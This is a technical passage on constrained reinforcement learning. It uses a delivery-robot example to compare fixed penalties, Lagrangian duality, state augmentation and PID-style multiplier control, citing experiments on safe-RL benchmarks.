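On the injury route, μ is 0.01 and σ² is about 10, so the bound for a loss of at least 100 is about 1 in 1,000. The true chance is 1 in 100,000. An operator using this bound who allowed such a loss on 1 trip in 10,000 would reject the route, even though the true chance is a tenth of the allowed rate. Canary's estimates also lose their advantage when very few runs have any cost, as on this route.

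Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks in which the total cost could exceed a set level in at most 2% of runs. Canary had the lowest violation rate on all three but gave up some return. In a small grid world with icy tiles, it exceeded the level in 1.6% of runs and had an average return of 0.67, while a CVaR-based method exceeded it in 2.0% of runs and had an average return of 0.93. However, only 53% of the CVaR-based method's training attempts met the 2% limit, compared with 87% of Canary's.

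Assuming a bell-shaped distribution of costs would make the limit look easier to meet, but the assumption can be badly wrong. For a simulated walking robot, Tangri and Calliess found that the chance of exceeding the level was about 2 million times as high as this assumption implied.

Tighter limits can also stop the agent from doing its task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on one navigation task, including limits based on CVaR and on the remaining cost allowance. As the constraints tightened, returns fell towards zero, yet the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above roughly 130, over five times the limit.

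Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots that had to stay below a speed limit. A CVaR-based method kept the worst tenth of outcomes within the limit in every training run on three of four tasks. In single training runs, lowering the ordinary limit on average cost also produced safe policies with good returns, so controlling the worst cases does not always require a risk measure like CVaR.

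Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often the agent can be both safe and productive. On one running task, every episode they checked was safe and the typical return was high, while on one navigation task only 7% of episodes were safe. They caution that at least one method controlled the worst cases on each speed-limit task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. If their explanation is right, the delivery robot is an easy case, because the slow route is always safe and costs the operator less than 5% of its pay.

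## Whether a fixed penalty can reproduce a constrained solution

Under the operator's limit, the delivery robot should take the fast route on 20% of trips, which gives an average pay of 10.1. No fixed penalty makes it do this. If the robot takes the fast route with probability q and loses K for each collision, its expected return is

10 + (0.5 − K/10,000) × q

This is a straight line in q, so unless the line is flat, expected return is highest when the robot takes the fast route on every trip or on none. At the break-even penalty of 5,000, every policy has an expected return of 10, so maximizing expected return does not favor taking the fast route on 20% of trips over taking it on none or all of them. This tie also depends on the operator knowing the collision rate exactly. If the true rate is 1% lower than the operator thinks, a robot with a penalty of 5,000 takes the fast route on every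 trip.

### Why the right price is not enough

Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example of the same problem. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0, or move to the right state, which earns 1. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1. A second reward is identical except that moving from left to right earns −1, and this reward must average at least 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

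Suppose the agent starts in the left state 80% of the time. If it always moves right, the second reward averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which violates the constraint. If it always stays, it meets the constraint, but the first reward averages only 0.2. The best feasible policy moves right on a quarter of its starts in the left state. The second reward then averages 0 and the first averages 0.4, twice its average under the best feasible policy that doesn't randomise.

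The right multiplier in this example is 1, which gives moving right a combined reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying, so all policies tie. The best constrained policy also depends on how often the agent starts in each state. If it starts on the left only 60% of the time, it can move right on two-thirds of those starts. A single reward can't reproduce this dependence, because an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best for every mix of starting states.

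Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that a designer who knows the right multiplier only has to maximise the combined reward. He explains the mistake with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She leaves Bob nothing to exploit only if she also chooses each move a third of the time.

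In the delivery example, the robot plays Alice's role, and whoever sets the penalty λ plays Bob's and tries to make the Lagrangian as low as possible. At a penalty of 5,000, the Lagrangian is 10.1 for every policy. If the robot always takes the fast route, raising the penalty lowers the Lagrangian. If it always takes the slow route, setting the penalty to zero lowers the Lagrangian to 10. If it takes the fast route on 20% of trips, the Lagrangian is 10.1 whatever the penalty.

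### The zero-duality-gap theorem

These examples seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero even when states and actions are continuous, provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. The duality gap is the difference between the best return of any feasible policy and the value that the Lagrangian reaches at the right penalty weight.

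The proof is based on how the best return changes with the cost limit. For the best policies at any two limits, there is a third policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between theirs, so its return and cost are halfway between theirs too. The curve of best return against limit therefore never falls below the straight line segment between any two of its points. A standard result in optimisation then implies that the gap is zero.

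The delivery robot's curve rises in a straight line from a reward of 10 at a limit of zero to 10.5 at a limit of 10 collisions per 100,000 trips, then stays flat. The right penalty per collision is the slope of this curve, which is 5,000 everywhere on the rising part. The same penalty therefore goes with a limit of 2, 5 or 8 collisions, so it doesn't specify which of these limits the operator has chosen.

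Paternain and colleagues concluded that penalties and limits express the same trade-offs. The same four researchers qualified this two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They showed that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian with the right multiplier, but that other policies may maximise it too, including infeasible ones. The zero gap guarantees that the two problems have the same optimal value, but not the same optimal policies. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian with the right multiplier, it is the constrained solution.

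Their example is an agent that patrols three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible in region 0. It can't stay in region 0 for two steps running, and it can't move directly between regions 1 and 2. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a coin at each step to choose between its two available actions, which results in its spending a third of its time in each region.

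Suppose the designer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 per step in region 0 and a fixed reward per step in each of the other two regions. If both of these are below 1, the agent spends half its time in region 0, which leaves too little for the others. If either is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the highest reward. If both are exactly 1, every region gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, so even the correct rewards don't determine how the agent should patrol.

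### A case where no coefficient works

In the delivery and patrol examples, the constrained solution is among the policies that tie. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from general optimisation where it isn't. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. As x increases, the cosine falls from 1 to 0 and the sine rises from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the cosine is about 0.87.

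With a fixed penalty coefficient c, the task becomes to minimise cos x + c sin x. The graph of this sum bulges upwards in the middle, so its lowest point is always at one end:

| Coefficient | Best x | Sine (limit 0.5) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | π/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | 0 or π/2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At c = 1, both ends score 1 and the constrained solution scores 1.37, which is worse than either. Ramirez and colleagues reached the constrained solution at every limit they tested, but they used a coefficient that changed during training.

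The delivery robot has the same problem if the operator rules out choosing routes at random. Suppose a third route has an average reward of 10.05 before collision penalties and has 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, exactly the limit. It is the best route that the operator can accept, but no collision penalty makes the robot choose it. If the penalty is below 5,000, the fast route has a higher expected return than the third route, and if it is above 5,000, the slow route does. At 5,000, the fast and slow routes both have an expected return of 10, compared with 9.95 for the third. A designer could still write a special reward for taking the third route, but would already need to know that it was the best acceptable one.

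If the operator allows random choices, the third route is no longer best, because taking the fast route on 20% of trips averages 10.1. Randomising also helps in the cosine example, where choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half keeps the average sine at 0.5 and lowers the average cosine from 0.87 to 0.5. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues relies on this kind of mixing, so it does not cover a designer who must commit to one deterministic policy.

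A gap can also arise when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must perform well in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive under uncertainty and shrinks to zero when the uncertainty disappears.

### The axioms that a constraint breaks

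Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to independence and continuity, two of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis. They assume that a designer with a constraint prefers any feasible policy to any infeasible one and, of two feasible policies, the one with the higher return. A delivery operator with these preferences violates both axioms.

The operator prefers always taking the slow route to always taking the fast one, because the fast one exceeds the collision limit. Suppose that a dispatcher sends the robot by the slow route on 90% of trips and the robot's own policy chooses the route on the rest. A policy of always choosing the fast route now leads to 1 collision per 100,000 trips, which is within the limit, and earns an average of 10.05. The slow route earns 10, so the operator's preference reverses. Independence rules out this reversal, because the dispatcher's decisions are the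 same under both policies.

The operator's preferences violate continuity at the limit. The operator ranks the 20% policy above the slow route and the slow route above the fast one, so continuity requires some gamble between the 20% policy and the fast route to be exactly as good as the slow route. No such gamble exists, because the 20% policy is already at the limit. Adding even a tiny chance of always taking the fast route makes the gamble infeasible, and the operator ranks it below the slow route.

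This result could mean that the preference is flawed. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of a goal. The delivery operator's attitude to harm is odd. At 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, the operator would not accept a third for any amount of money, but would not give up a cent to prevent the second. The harm to pedestrians doesn't change so abruptly.

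Other researchers see a limit in scalar reward, which is reward expressed as a single number. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological needs often work as minimum requirements. An animal might do best by foraging half the time, whereas a scalar reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient, and develops an alternative with a strict order of priorities. That alternative wouldn't reproduce the operator's limit, because an operator who gave safety strict priority would always choose the slow route.

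The first reading is more convincing if the limit is meant to measure harm, since a penalty equal to the damage would do that better. The second is more convincing if the limit comes from outside, for example from a city that will withdraw the operator's licence after too many collisions. But a city would count actual collisions, not expected ones, and a preference about actual totals can satisfy all the axioms if the agent keeps count.

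### Penalising only the excess

A penalty can produce the 20% policy if it applies only to the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit. With a penalty factor κ, the robot's objective becomes

10 + 0.5q − κ × max(0, q/10,000 − 0.00002)

Up to q = 0.2 there is no penalty, so the objective rises with q. Beyond that point, the extra penalty outweighs the extra pay if κ is above 5,000, and the objective falls. The peak is at exactly 20%, however large κ is:

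| Penalty or factor | Fast trips, penalty on every collision | Fast trips, penalty on the excess only |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | Anything from 0% to 100% | Anything from 20% to 100% |
| 6,000 | 0% | 20% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 20% |

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) built a training algorithm, P3O, on this idea in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the penalised and constrained versions of each policy update have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. Such a penalty is "exact" because a finite κ is enough. In the delivery example, κ has to be strictly larger than the multiplier, because a κ of 5,000 still leaves a tie.

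*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a lemma that explains why a finite penalty factor is enough. A policy can beat the constrained optimum by at most the multiplier times the policy's excess cost. Always taking the fast route earns 0.4 more than the optimum and exceeds the limit by 0.00008. The multiplier is 5,000, and 5,000 × 0.00008 = 0.4, so any larger penalty factor more than cancels the gain.

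The same paper shows how to bound the multiplier using a policy that is comfortably within the limit. For the delivery robot, that policy is the slow route. Any other policy can earn at most 0.5 more per trip than the slow route, which is 0.00002 below the limit, so the multiplier is at most 0.5/0.00002 = 25,000. The operator can therefore choose a large enough factor without knowing how dangerous the fast route is.

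A penalty factor κ that is much larger than necessary can still do harm in practice. P3O calculates each update from data that the previous policy collected, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this grows in proportion to κ. One version of their algorithm therefore starts with a smaller κ and gradually raises it up to a maximum.

Unlike a fixed penalty for each collision, P3O penalizes collisions only when the policy's average collision rate exceeds the limit. That average can't be determined from a single trip, so the designer can't include the penalty in the reward for a trip. The algorithm has to record collisions separately, estimate their average rate and compare it with the limit. P3O is therefore a way of solving a constrained MDP, as Zhang and colleagues present it. Ramirez and colleagues likewise exclude penalties on constraint violations from their criticism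 of fixed penalties.

### Adding past costs to the state

Another option is to keep a single reward but include the number of collisions so far in the agent's state. Suppose the delivery robot works in series of 100,000 trips, and the count restarts with each series. The first two collisions in a series carry no penalty, and each later one carries a penalty of 6,000. The best policy takes the fast route until the second collision and the slow route for the rest of the series.

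The second collision comes after about 20,000 trips on average, so the robot takes the fast route on about 20% of trips and earns an average of about 10.1. This matches the constrained solution without any random choices. It also keeps every series to 2 collisions or fewer, whereas a robot that chose the fast route at random on 20% of trips would exceed 2 in about a third of series. But people who meet the robot early in a series bear all the risk.

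Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) developed a general method of this kind in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. In the main version, if a run's total cost exceeds the limit, λ times that entire cost is subtracted from its reward. Other runs keep their ordinary reward. They proved that if λ is large enough, the best policy under this penalty meets a limit on the expected cost.

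Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee the highest feasible return, however, as their own example shows. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The average cost may be at most 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. With λ at 1.1, their method takes the third route on 80% of trips, for an average reward of 4. A Lagrangian penalty applied on every run gives the same result but needs λ to be at least 2.6. Taking the third route on only half of trips would give an average cost of exactly 4 and an average reward of 5.5, but neither penalty produces this split.

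In another version, a run loses only λ times its excess over the limit, as in the delivery example. Jiang and colleagues proved that this penalty is equivalent to limiting the average excess, and that the permitted excess shrinks to zero as λ grows. A large λ is therefore stricter than a limit on expected cost. The size of the penalty also matters in other methods that track past costs. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts its own bounded penalty with an earlier method in which the reward drops to minus infinity once the budget runs out.

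Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the current penalty to the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for each penalty. After deployment, the penalty keeps adjusting to the measured cost, as it does in ordinary constrained training. The delivery robot would take the fast route while the penalty was below 5,000. After about 10,000 trips, on average, a collision would raise the penalty, and the robot would take the slow route for about 40,000 trips while the penalty fell. It would therefore take the fast route on 20% of trips and have 2 collisions per 100,000 trips.

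They proved that under this method long-run averages meet every limit, and that the return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a simulated patrol of four regions, with minimum shares of time from 5% to 20%, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

These methods give supporters of a single reward a good argument. Szepesvári showed that a constrained MDP generally can't be converted into an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions, but a single reward can do much more with a larger state. However, the penalty for a collision then depends on what has happened before, so choosing a bigger K would not have the same effect, and the designer still has to supply the limit.

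### When a fixed penalty is close enough

For the delivery robot, a penalty above 5,000 reduces pay by only about 1% compared with the constrained solution. An operator might accept that loss to avoid random choices, which Szepesvári notes are hard to explain and justify to the people they affect. In his two-state example, however, the loss is half the return. Insisting on a deterministic policy can also make the problem much harder to solve, because checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

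Sometimes the best feasible policy is deterministic. Suppose the third route, with its 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, yielded 10.2 instead of 10.05. It would be better than any mixture of the fast and slow routes that stays within the limit, and any penalty between 3,750 and 10,000 would make the robot choose it.

*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) gives a more general result for tasks in which the chance of being in any one exact state is zero, for example because position varies continuously. In these tasks, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same return and costs. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on this result to search only deterministic policies.

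The delivery robot could take the fast route whenever the last three digits of the time in milliseconds were below 200. A fixed penalty still wouldn't lead it to this policy, because those digits affect neither pay nor risk, and all the policies would still tie. A penalty works better when the varying details affect pay or risk, as traffic and weather do.

Even in tasks with a finite number of states, the constrained solution seldom needs much randomness. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result from Altman's book that some optimal policy randomises in at most one state per constraint. Suppose the robot serves 1,000 addresses equally often, and the fast route always gives 0.5 more reward than the slow one. The fast route's collision chance rises evenly from 1 in 5 million at the safest address to 1 in 5,000 at the most dangerous. The constrained solution takes the fast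 route to the 446 safest addresses and the slow route to the 553 most dangerous, and chooses between the routes at random for the one address in between.

With a penalty of 5,600, the robot takes the fast route to the same 446 addresses and the slow route to the rest. It loses less than 0.0004 per trip compared with the constrained solution. A wrong penalty also does less damage here than with two routes to a single address. At 5,100, the robot has 2.4 collisions per 100,000 trips, which is above the limit but far below the 10 it would have if it always took the fast route. A suitable fixed penalty exists in this case, but the operator still has to find it.

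## Why Lagrangian training oscillates and what damps it

A Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier λ during training to find the right penalty. With the simplest version, the delivery robot's share of fast trips never stops rising above the limit and falling back below it, even if every measurement of the collision rate is exact.

### The robot as a weight on a spring

Let x be the share of trips by the fast route. The arithmetic is easier with cost in units of 1 collision per 10,000 trips. The cost of a policy is then x itself, the limit is 0.2, and the right price is 0.5 instead of 5,000. The Lagrangian becomes

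L = 10 + 0.5x − λ(x − 0.2)

Training moves x in the direction that raises L, and λ in the direction that lowers it:

rate of change of x = η(0.5 − λ)

rate of change of λ = α(x − 0.2)

Here η is the step size for the policy and α is the step size for the multiplier.

Suppose both step sizes are 0.1 and training reaches x = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. The two routes are equally attractive at this λ, so x is momentarily constant. But 0.3 is above the limit, so λ rises and x starts to fall. When x is back at 0.2, λ has reached 0.6, and x keeps falling to 0.1. By then λ has dropped back to 0.5 and is still falling, so x rises again to 0.3.

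Combining the two equations gives

acceleration of x = −ηα(x − 0.2)

This is the equation for a weight on a spring without friction. One full cycle takes 2π/√(ηα) updates, or about 63 with these step sizes. The robot's collision rate swings between 1 and 3 per 100,000 trips and is above the limit for half of training. The Lagrange multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the collision rate does. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

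The size of x's swing depends on the ratio of the step sizes. If x starts at the limit of 0.2 and λ starts at zero, x swings by 0.5 × √(η/α) on either side of the limit. With α 100 times as large as η, x stays between 0.15 and 0.25. The multiplier λ still swings between 0 and 1, peaking at twice its correct value.

### What discrete updates change

A computer updates x and λ in discrete steps, which makes the oscillation worse. If each update uses the old values of both, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + ηα). With step sizes of 0.1, that is 0.5% per update, which compounds to 37% per cycle. Starting from x = 0.3, the swings grow until x hits zero by the third cycle. The growth then stops because the share of fast trips can't be negative. From then on, training repeats the same cycle of about 65 updates, with x ranging from 0 to 43%. At the peak, the robot has 4.3 collisions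 per 100,000 trips, more than twice the limit.

The average over training still looks right. Each update changes λ by α(x − 0.2), so after K updates

average x = 0.2 + (total change in λ) / (αK)

The Lagrange multiplier stays between 0.28 and 0.75 in the repeating cycle, so the last term shrinks as training goes on. After 1,000 updates, the average share of fast trips is within 0.3 percentage points of 20%, although the current policy's share may be far from 20%.

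The algorithm can stop the outward spiral by updating the multiplier first and then using its new value to update the policy. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) recommends these alternating updates, citing earlier work which proved that they stay bounded on problems like the robot's, while simultaneous updates diverge. The change to the code is small and requires no extra measurements, but it only keeps the swing from growing, so the robot still circles the solution.

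### Where friction comes from

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, proposed this way of training under constraints in the late 1980s, for neural models in general. Suppose the task is to minimise f(x) while keeping g(x) at zero, where x now stands for all the model's parameters. Stooke and colleagues restate the resulting motion as

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

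Here x′ is the velocity of the parameters, x″ is their acceleration, and ∇g is the direction in which g rises fastest. The last term is the spring, which pulls the parameters towards the constraint. The middle term is friction, and its strength A depends on how sharply f and g curve. Platt and Barr proved that training converges to a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, so that there is friction in every direction.

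The delivery robot has no damping because its reward and collision rate are both linear in x. Suppose instead that the fast route gets congested, so that the extra reward for one more fast trip is 0.6 − 0.5x. The solution is still x = 0.2 with a multiplier of 0.5, but A is now 0.5, so each swing is about a quarter of the size of the one before, even with simultaneous updates.

Curvature can also make the swings grow. In the earlier example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, A is about −1.15 at the constrained solution. This acts as negative friction, so a method needs another source of friction to reach that solution. The reward and cost of a neural-network policy can curve either way, so a designer can't count on A being positive.

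### The dispute over step sizes

Researchers disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should change faster. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on a slower multiplier, which gives the policy time to adapt to each value of the multiplier, but that the policy may then break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

Szepesvári raises a more basic objection in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, that only the slower-changing of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier settles. If the delivery robot's policy changes much faster than the multiplier, the robot nearly always has the best policy for the current multiplier, which is to take the fast route on every trip or on none. The multiplier settles near 0.5, but the robot keeps switching between these two policies, so its final policy has either 10 collisions per 100,000 trips or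 none.

If the multiplier changes much faster, it rises sharply as soon as x exceeds 0.2 and falls sharply soon after x drops below 0.2. This pushes x back to 0.2 from both sides, so the policy settles while the multiplier stays erratic.

Szepesvári simulated a task with one state and two actions, in which the best policy chooses each action half the time. When the step sizes at update k were 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for the multiplier, the policy settled at the right value. When the step sizes were swapped, the multiplier settled but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Almost every paper on learning in constrained MDPs that used two speeds had chosen the second arrangement, in which the policy takes larger steps than the multiplier. The first arrangement still oscillated and converged worryingly slowly for such a simple task, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis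 of it.

This objection doesn't invalidate the proofs, because a slowly updated multiplier can work when each value of the multiplier λ has a single best policy. On the congested route, the best share of fast trips is 1.2 − 2λ, so the share approaches 0.2 as λ approaches 0.5. The objection applies when several policies tie at the right value of λ, which always happens in an MDP with finitely many states and actions when every solution has to randomise.

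In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, larger multiplier steps made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but eventually lowered the return. With the largest steps, the penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the agent could no longer learn steadily from the reward.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat that adjusts the heating to hold a room at a set temperature. The ordinary Lagrangian update is integral control, because λ depends on the running total of past violations. Engineers have long known that this kind of control can overshoot, and the usual remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

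λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × total + K_D × increase)

The excess is the current cost minus the limit. The total is the sum of past excesses, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. The increase is how much the cost has risen since an earlier measurement, or zero if it has fallen. The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

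- **Proportional term.** The price rises as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, and this part of the price vanishes as soon as the cost is back at the limit.
- **Integral term.** At the solution the excess is zero, but the delivery robot still needs a price of 0.5 to stay there. The total supplies it.
- **Derivative term.** The price rises while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the limit.

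For the delivery robot, the proportional term adds the missing friction. The equation becomes

x″ + ηK_P x′ + ηα(x − 0.2) = 0

with α equal to K_I. With both step sizes at 0.1 and K_P = 1, each swing is less than 3% of the size of the one before. At K_P = 2 the oscillation disappears. The derivative term doesn't shrink the swings in this example, but it does slow each rise in the share of fast trips.

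Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym's DoggoButton1 task, in which a four-legged robot with 12 joints has to reach and press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. They limited the cost per episode to 50, 100, 150 or 200. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the cost oscillated around the limit. With K_P = 1, the oscillations died down and the reward remained good. At a limit of 200, adding the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

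In DoggoGoal2, where the same robot walks to a series of targets, the experiments used a limit of 50 and a wide range of values for K_I. A K_P of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of background noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. The proportional term therefore made the exact choice of K_I matter much less. It also reduced total violations during training in three other tasks over most of the same range of K_I.

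Like a fixed penalty, these gains depend on the units of reward. If the delivery operator switched from dollars to cents, all three would have to be 100 times larger to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. With this rescaling, training in a simple navigation task was almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 10 or by 0.1.

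The proportional and derivative terms respond to the latest measurements, so they pass on measurement noise, which is a particular problem when collisions are rare. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms with moving averages.

Standard ways of speeding up neural-network training don't provide the same damping. Momentum, for example, repeats part of the previous update, which keeps the multiplier rising after it should have started to fall. Sohrabi and colleagues compared several such methods with their own version of PI control (PID without the derivative term) on the problem of separating two classes of data by the widest possible margin. After they tuned the settings for each method, only PI control reached the right multipliers, although every method classified the training data perfectly.

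An older fix, dual restarts, resets λ to zero whenever the model is strictly within the limit. This prevents a leftover penalty from pushing the cost too low, but it fails if the measurements are noisy. Most batches of the delivery robot's trips would contain no collisions, so the algorithm would keep resetting λ to zero.

### PI control as an augmented Lagrangian

A much older technique, the augmented Lagrangian method, turns out to be closely related. It subtracts a further penalty from the Lagrangian that grows with the square of the excess. For the delivery robot, with strength c, the objective is

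10 + 0.5x − λ(x − 0.2) − (c/2)(x − 0.2)²

The slope of this objective is 0.5 − λ − c(x − 0.2), so the effective multiplier is λ + c(x − 0.2). PI control gives the same multiplier when K_P = c.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that this equivalence holds in general, so the augmented Lagrangian method's guarantees carry over to PI control. It also shows that a larger proportional gain lets training reach more of the constrained solutions but makes the problem numerically harder. In the cosine example, friction at the solution becomes positive once the gain exceeds about 1.54.

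PI control and the quadratic penalty both add the same curvature term to A. Stooke and colleagues suggested that PI control avoids this term, but their version of A already contains it, because the λ there includes the proportional part of the multiplier.

The equivalence holds only if the policy takes a single gradient step after each update of the multiplier. If it takes several, PI control holds the multiplier fixed throughout, while the quadratic penalty weakens as x approaches the limit. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms take several steps, as Stooke and colleagues did, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their experiments. In such cases, *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* recommends using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

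### A moving target

PID control still requires the designer to choose three gains, and good values for one task may not suit another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything unknown about how the cost changes, including noise and the policy's own learning, as one disturbance. A small calculation called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier compensates for it. The algorithm sets the observer's speed according to how abruptly the cost has been changing.

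ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit. If the delivery robot began with fast trips only and the target closed in at a rate of 0.1 per update, the target would be 52% after 20 updates and 23% after 50. This keeps the multiplier from building up while the policy is still far from feasible. Once the target reaches the limit, the formula has the same three terms as PID control.

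Zhang and colleagues combined ADRC with four base algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. They measured how much of training was in violation of the limit:

| Base algorithm and task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
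| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but by only a few points in two of them, and its best rate was still 29%. Much of the benefit came from the moving target. In one set of runs with PPO on RacecarGoal, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. The theory is less conclusive than the experiments, because the theorem about faster responses compares ADRC with purely integral control, not PID.

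### Adjusting for how sensitive the cost is

A strong correction overshoots where a small change to the policy changes the cost a lot, and a weak one takes a long time to restore safety where the cost barely responds. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a quadratic penalty that applies only above the cost limit, and divides it by the square of the cost's gradient. The designer chooses what fraction of the violation each correction should aim to remove.

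This scaling could help with rare events because they produce small gradients. In the original units, the delivery robot's collision rate changes by only 0.0001 as x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 0.3, a plain proportional term with a gain of 1 would add 0.00001 to a multiplier of about 5,000. CSPO would add 300 if the designer had chosen to remove 30% of the violation. But the actual algorithm caps the scaling factor, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that gradient estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse.

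They tested CSPO on nine tasks with a limit of 25 per episode and five training runs per task. In the four navigation tasks, the returns were as follows, with average costs in brackets:

| Task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| PointButton | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| CarGoal | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 27.11 (24.0) |
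| CarButton | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.70 (23.4) |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit in all nine tasks, while the ordinary Lagrangian method and PID each exceeded it in four. CSPO didn't always have the highest return. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PID had a return of 2,798 and CSPO 2,008, and both were within the cost limit.

PID's very low returns in navigation conflict with Stooke and colleagues' finding that it keeps returns high. They tuned their gains by hand, so unsuitable gains are a likely explanation, though differences in the tasks or code could also be responsible. Damping that works well in one set of experiments may not work as well in another.

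The table's figures are averages over the last 100 of 500 training rounds, and as the delivery robot's cycle shows, an average cost of 24 doesn't mean that the final policy had a cost of 24. Belouadah and colleagues therefore recorded how often each method broke the limit and how quickly it recovered. For a simulated humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 rounds to return to safety where the cost responded weakly to changes in the policy, and 6.2 rounds where it responded strongly. Recovery was slower in the second case because CSPO deliberately makes smaller corrections there to avoid overshooting.

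### A separate price for every state

Oscillation is harder to control when a limit applies at every state instead of to the average. Each state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier. A delivery robot, for example, might need a large multiplier near a school crossing and a multiplier of zero in an empty car park. When there are too many states to list, the algorithm trains a neural network to output the multiplier for each one.

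Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why using a network to set a multiplier for each state makes the oscillations worse. When the multiplier rises too far at one state, it also rises at similar states, so the robot may start avoiding safe places near a hazard. As the policy changes, the robot stops visiting some dangerous states, and the network may no longer output the multipliers it learned for them.

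ALaM has two safeguards. It adds the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, which responds immediately to constraint violations while the multiplier network is still adjusting. It also calculates a target multiplier for each state and trains the network to match it, because updating the network's parameters in proportion to the violation can change the multipliers by quite different amounts from those the theory requires.

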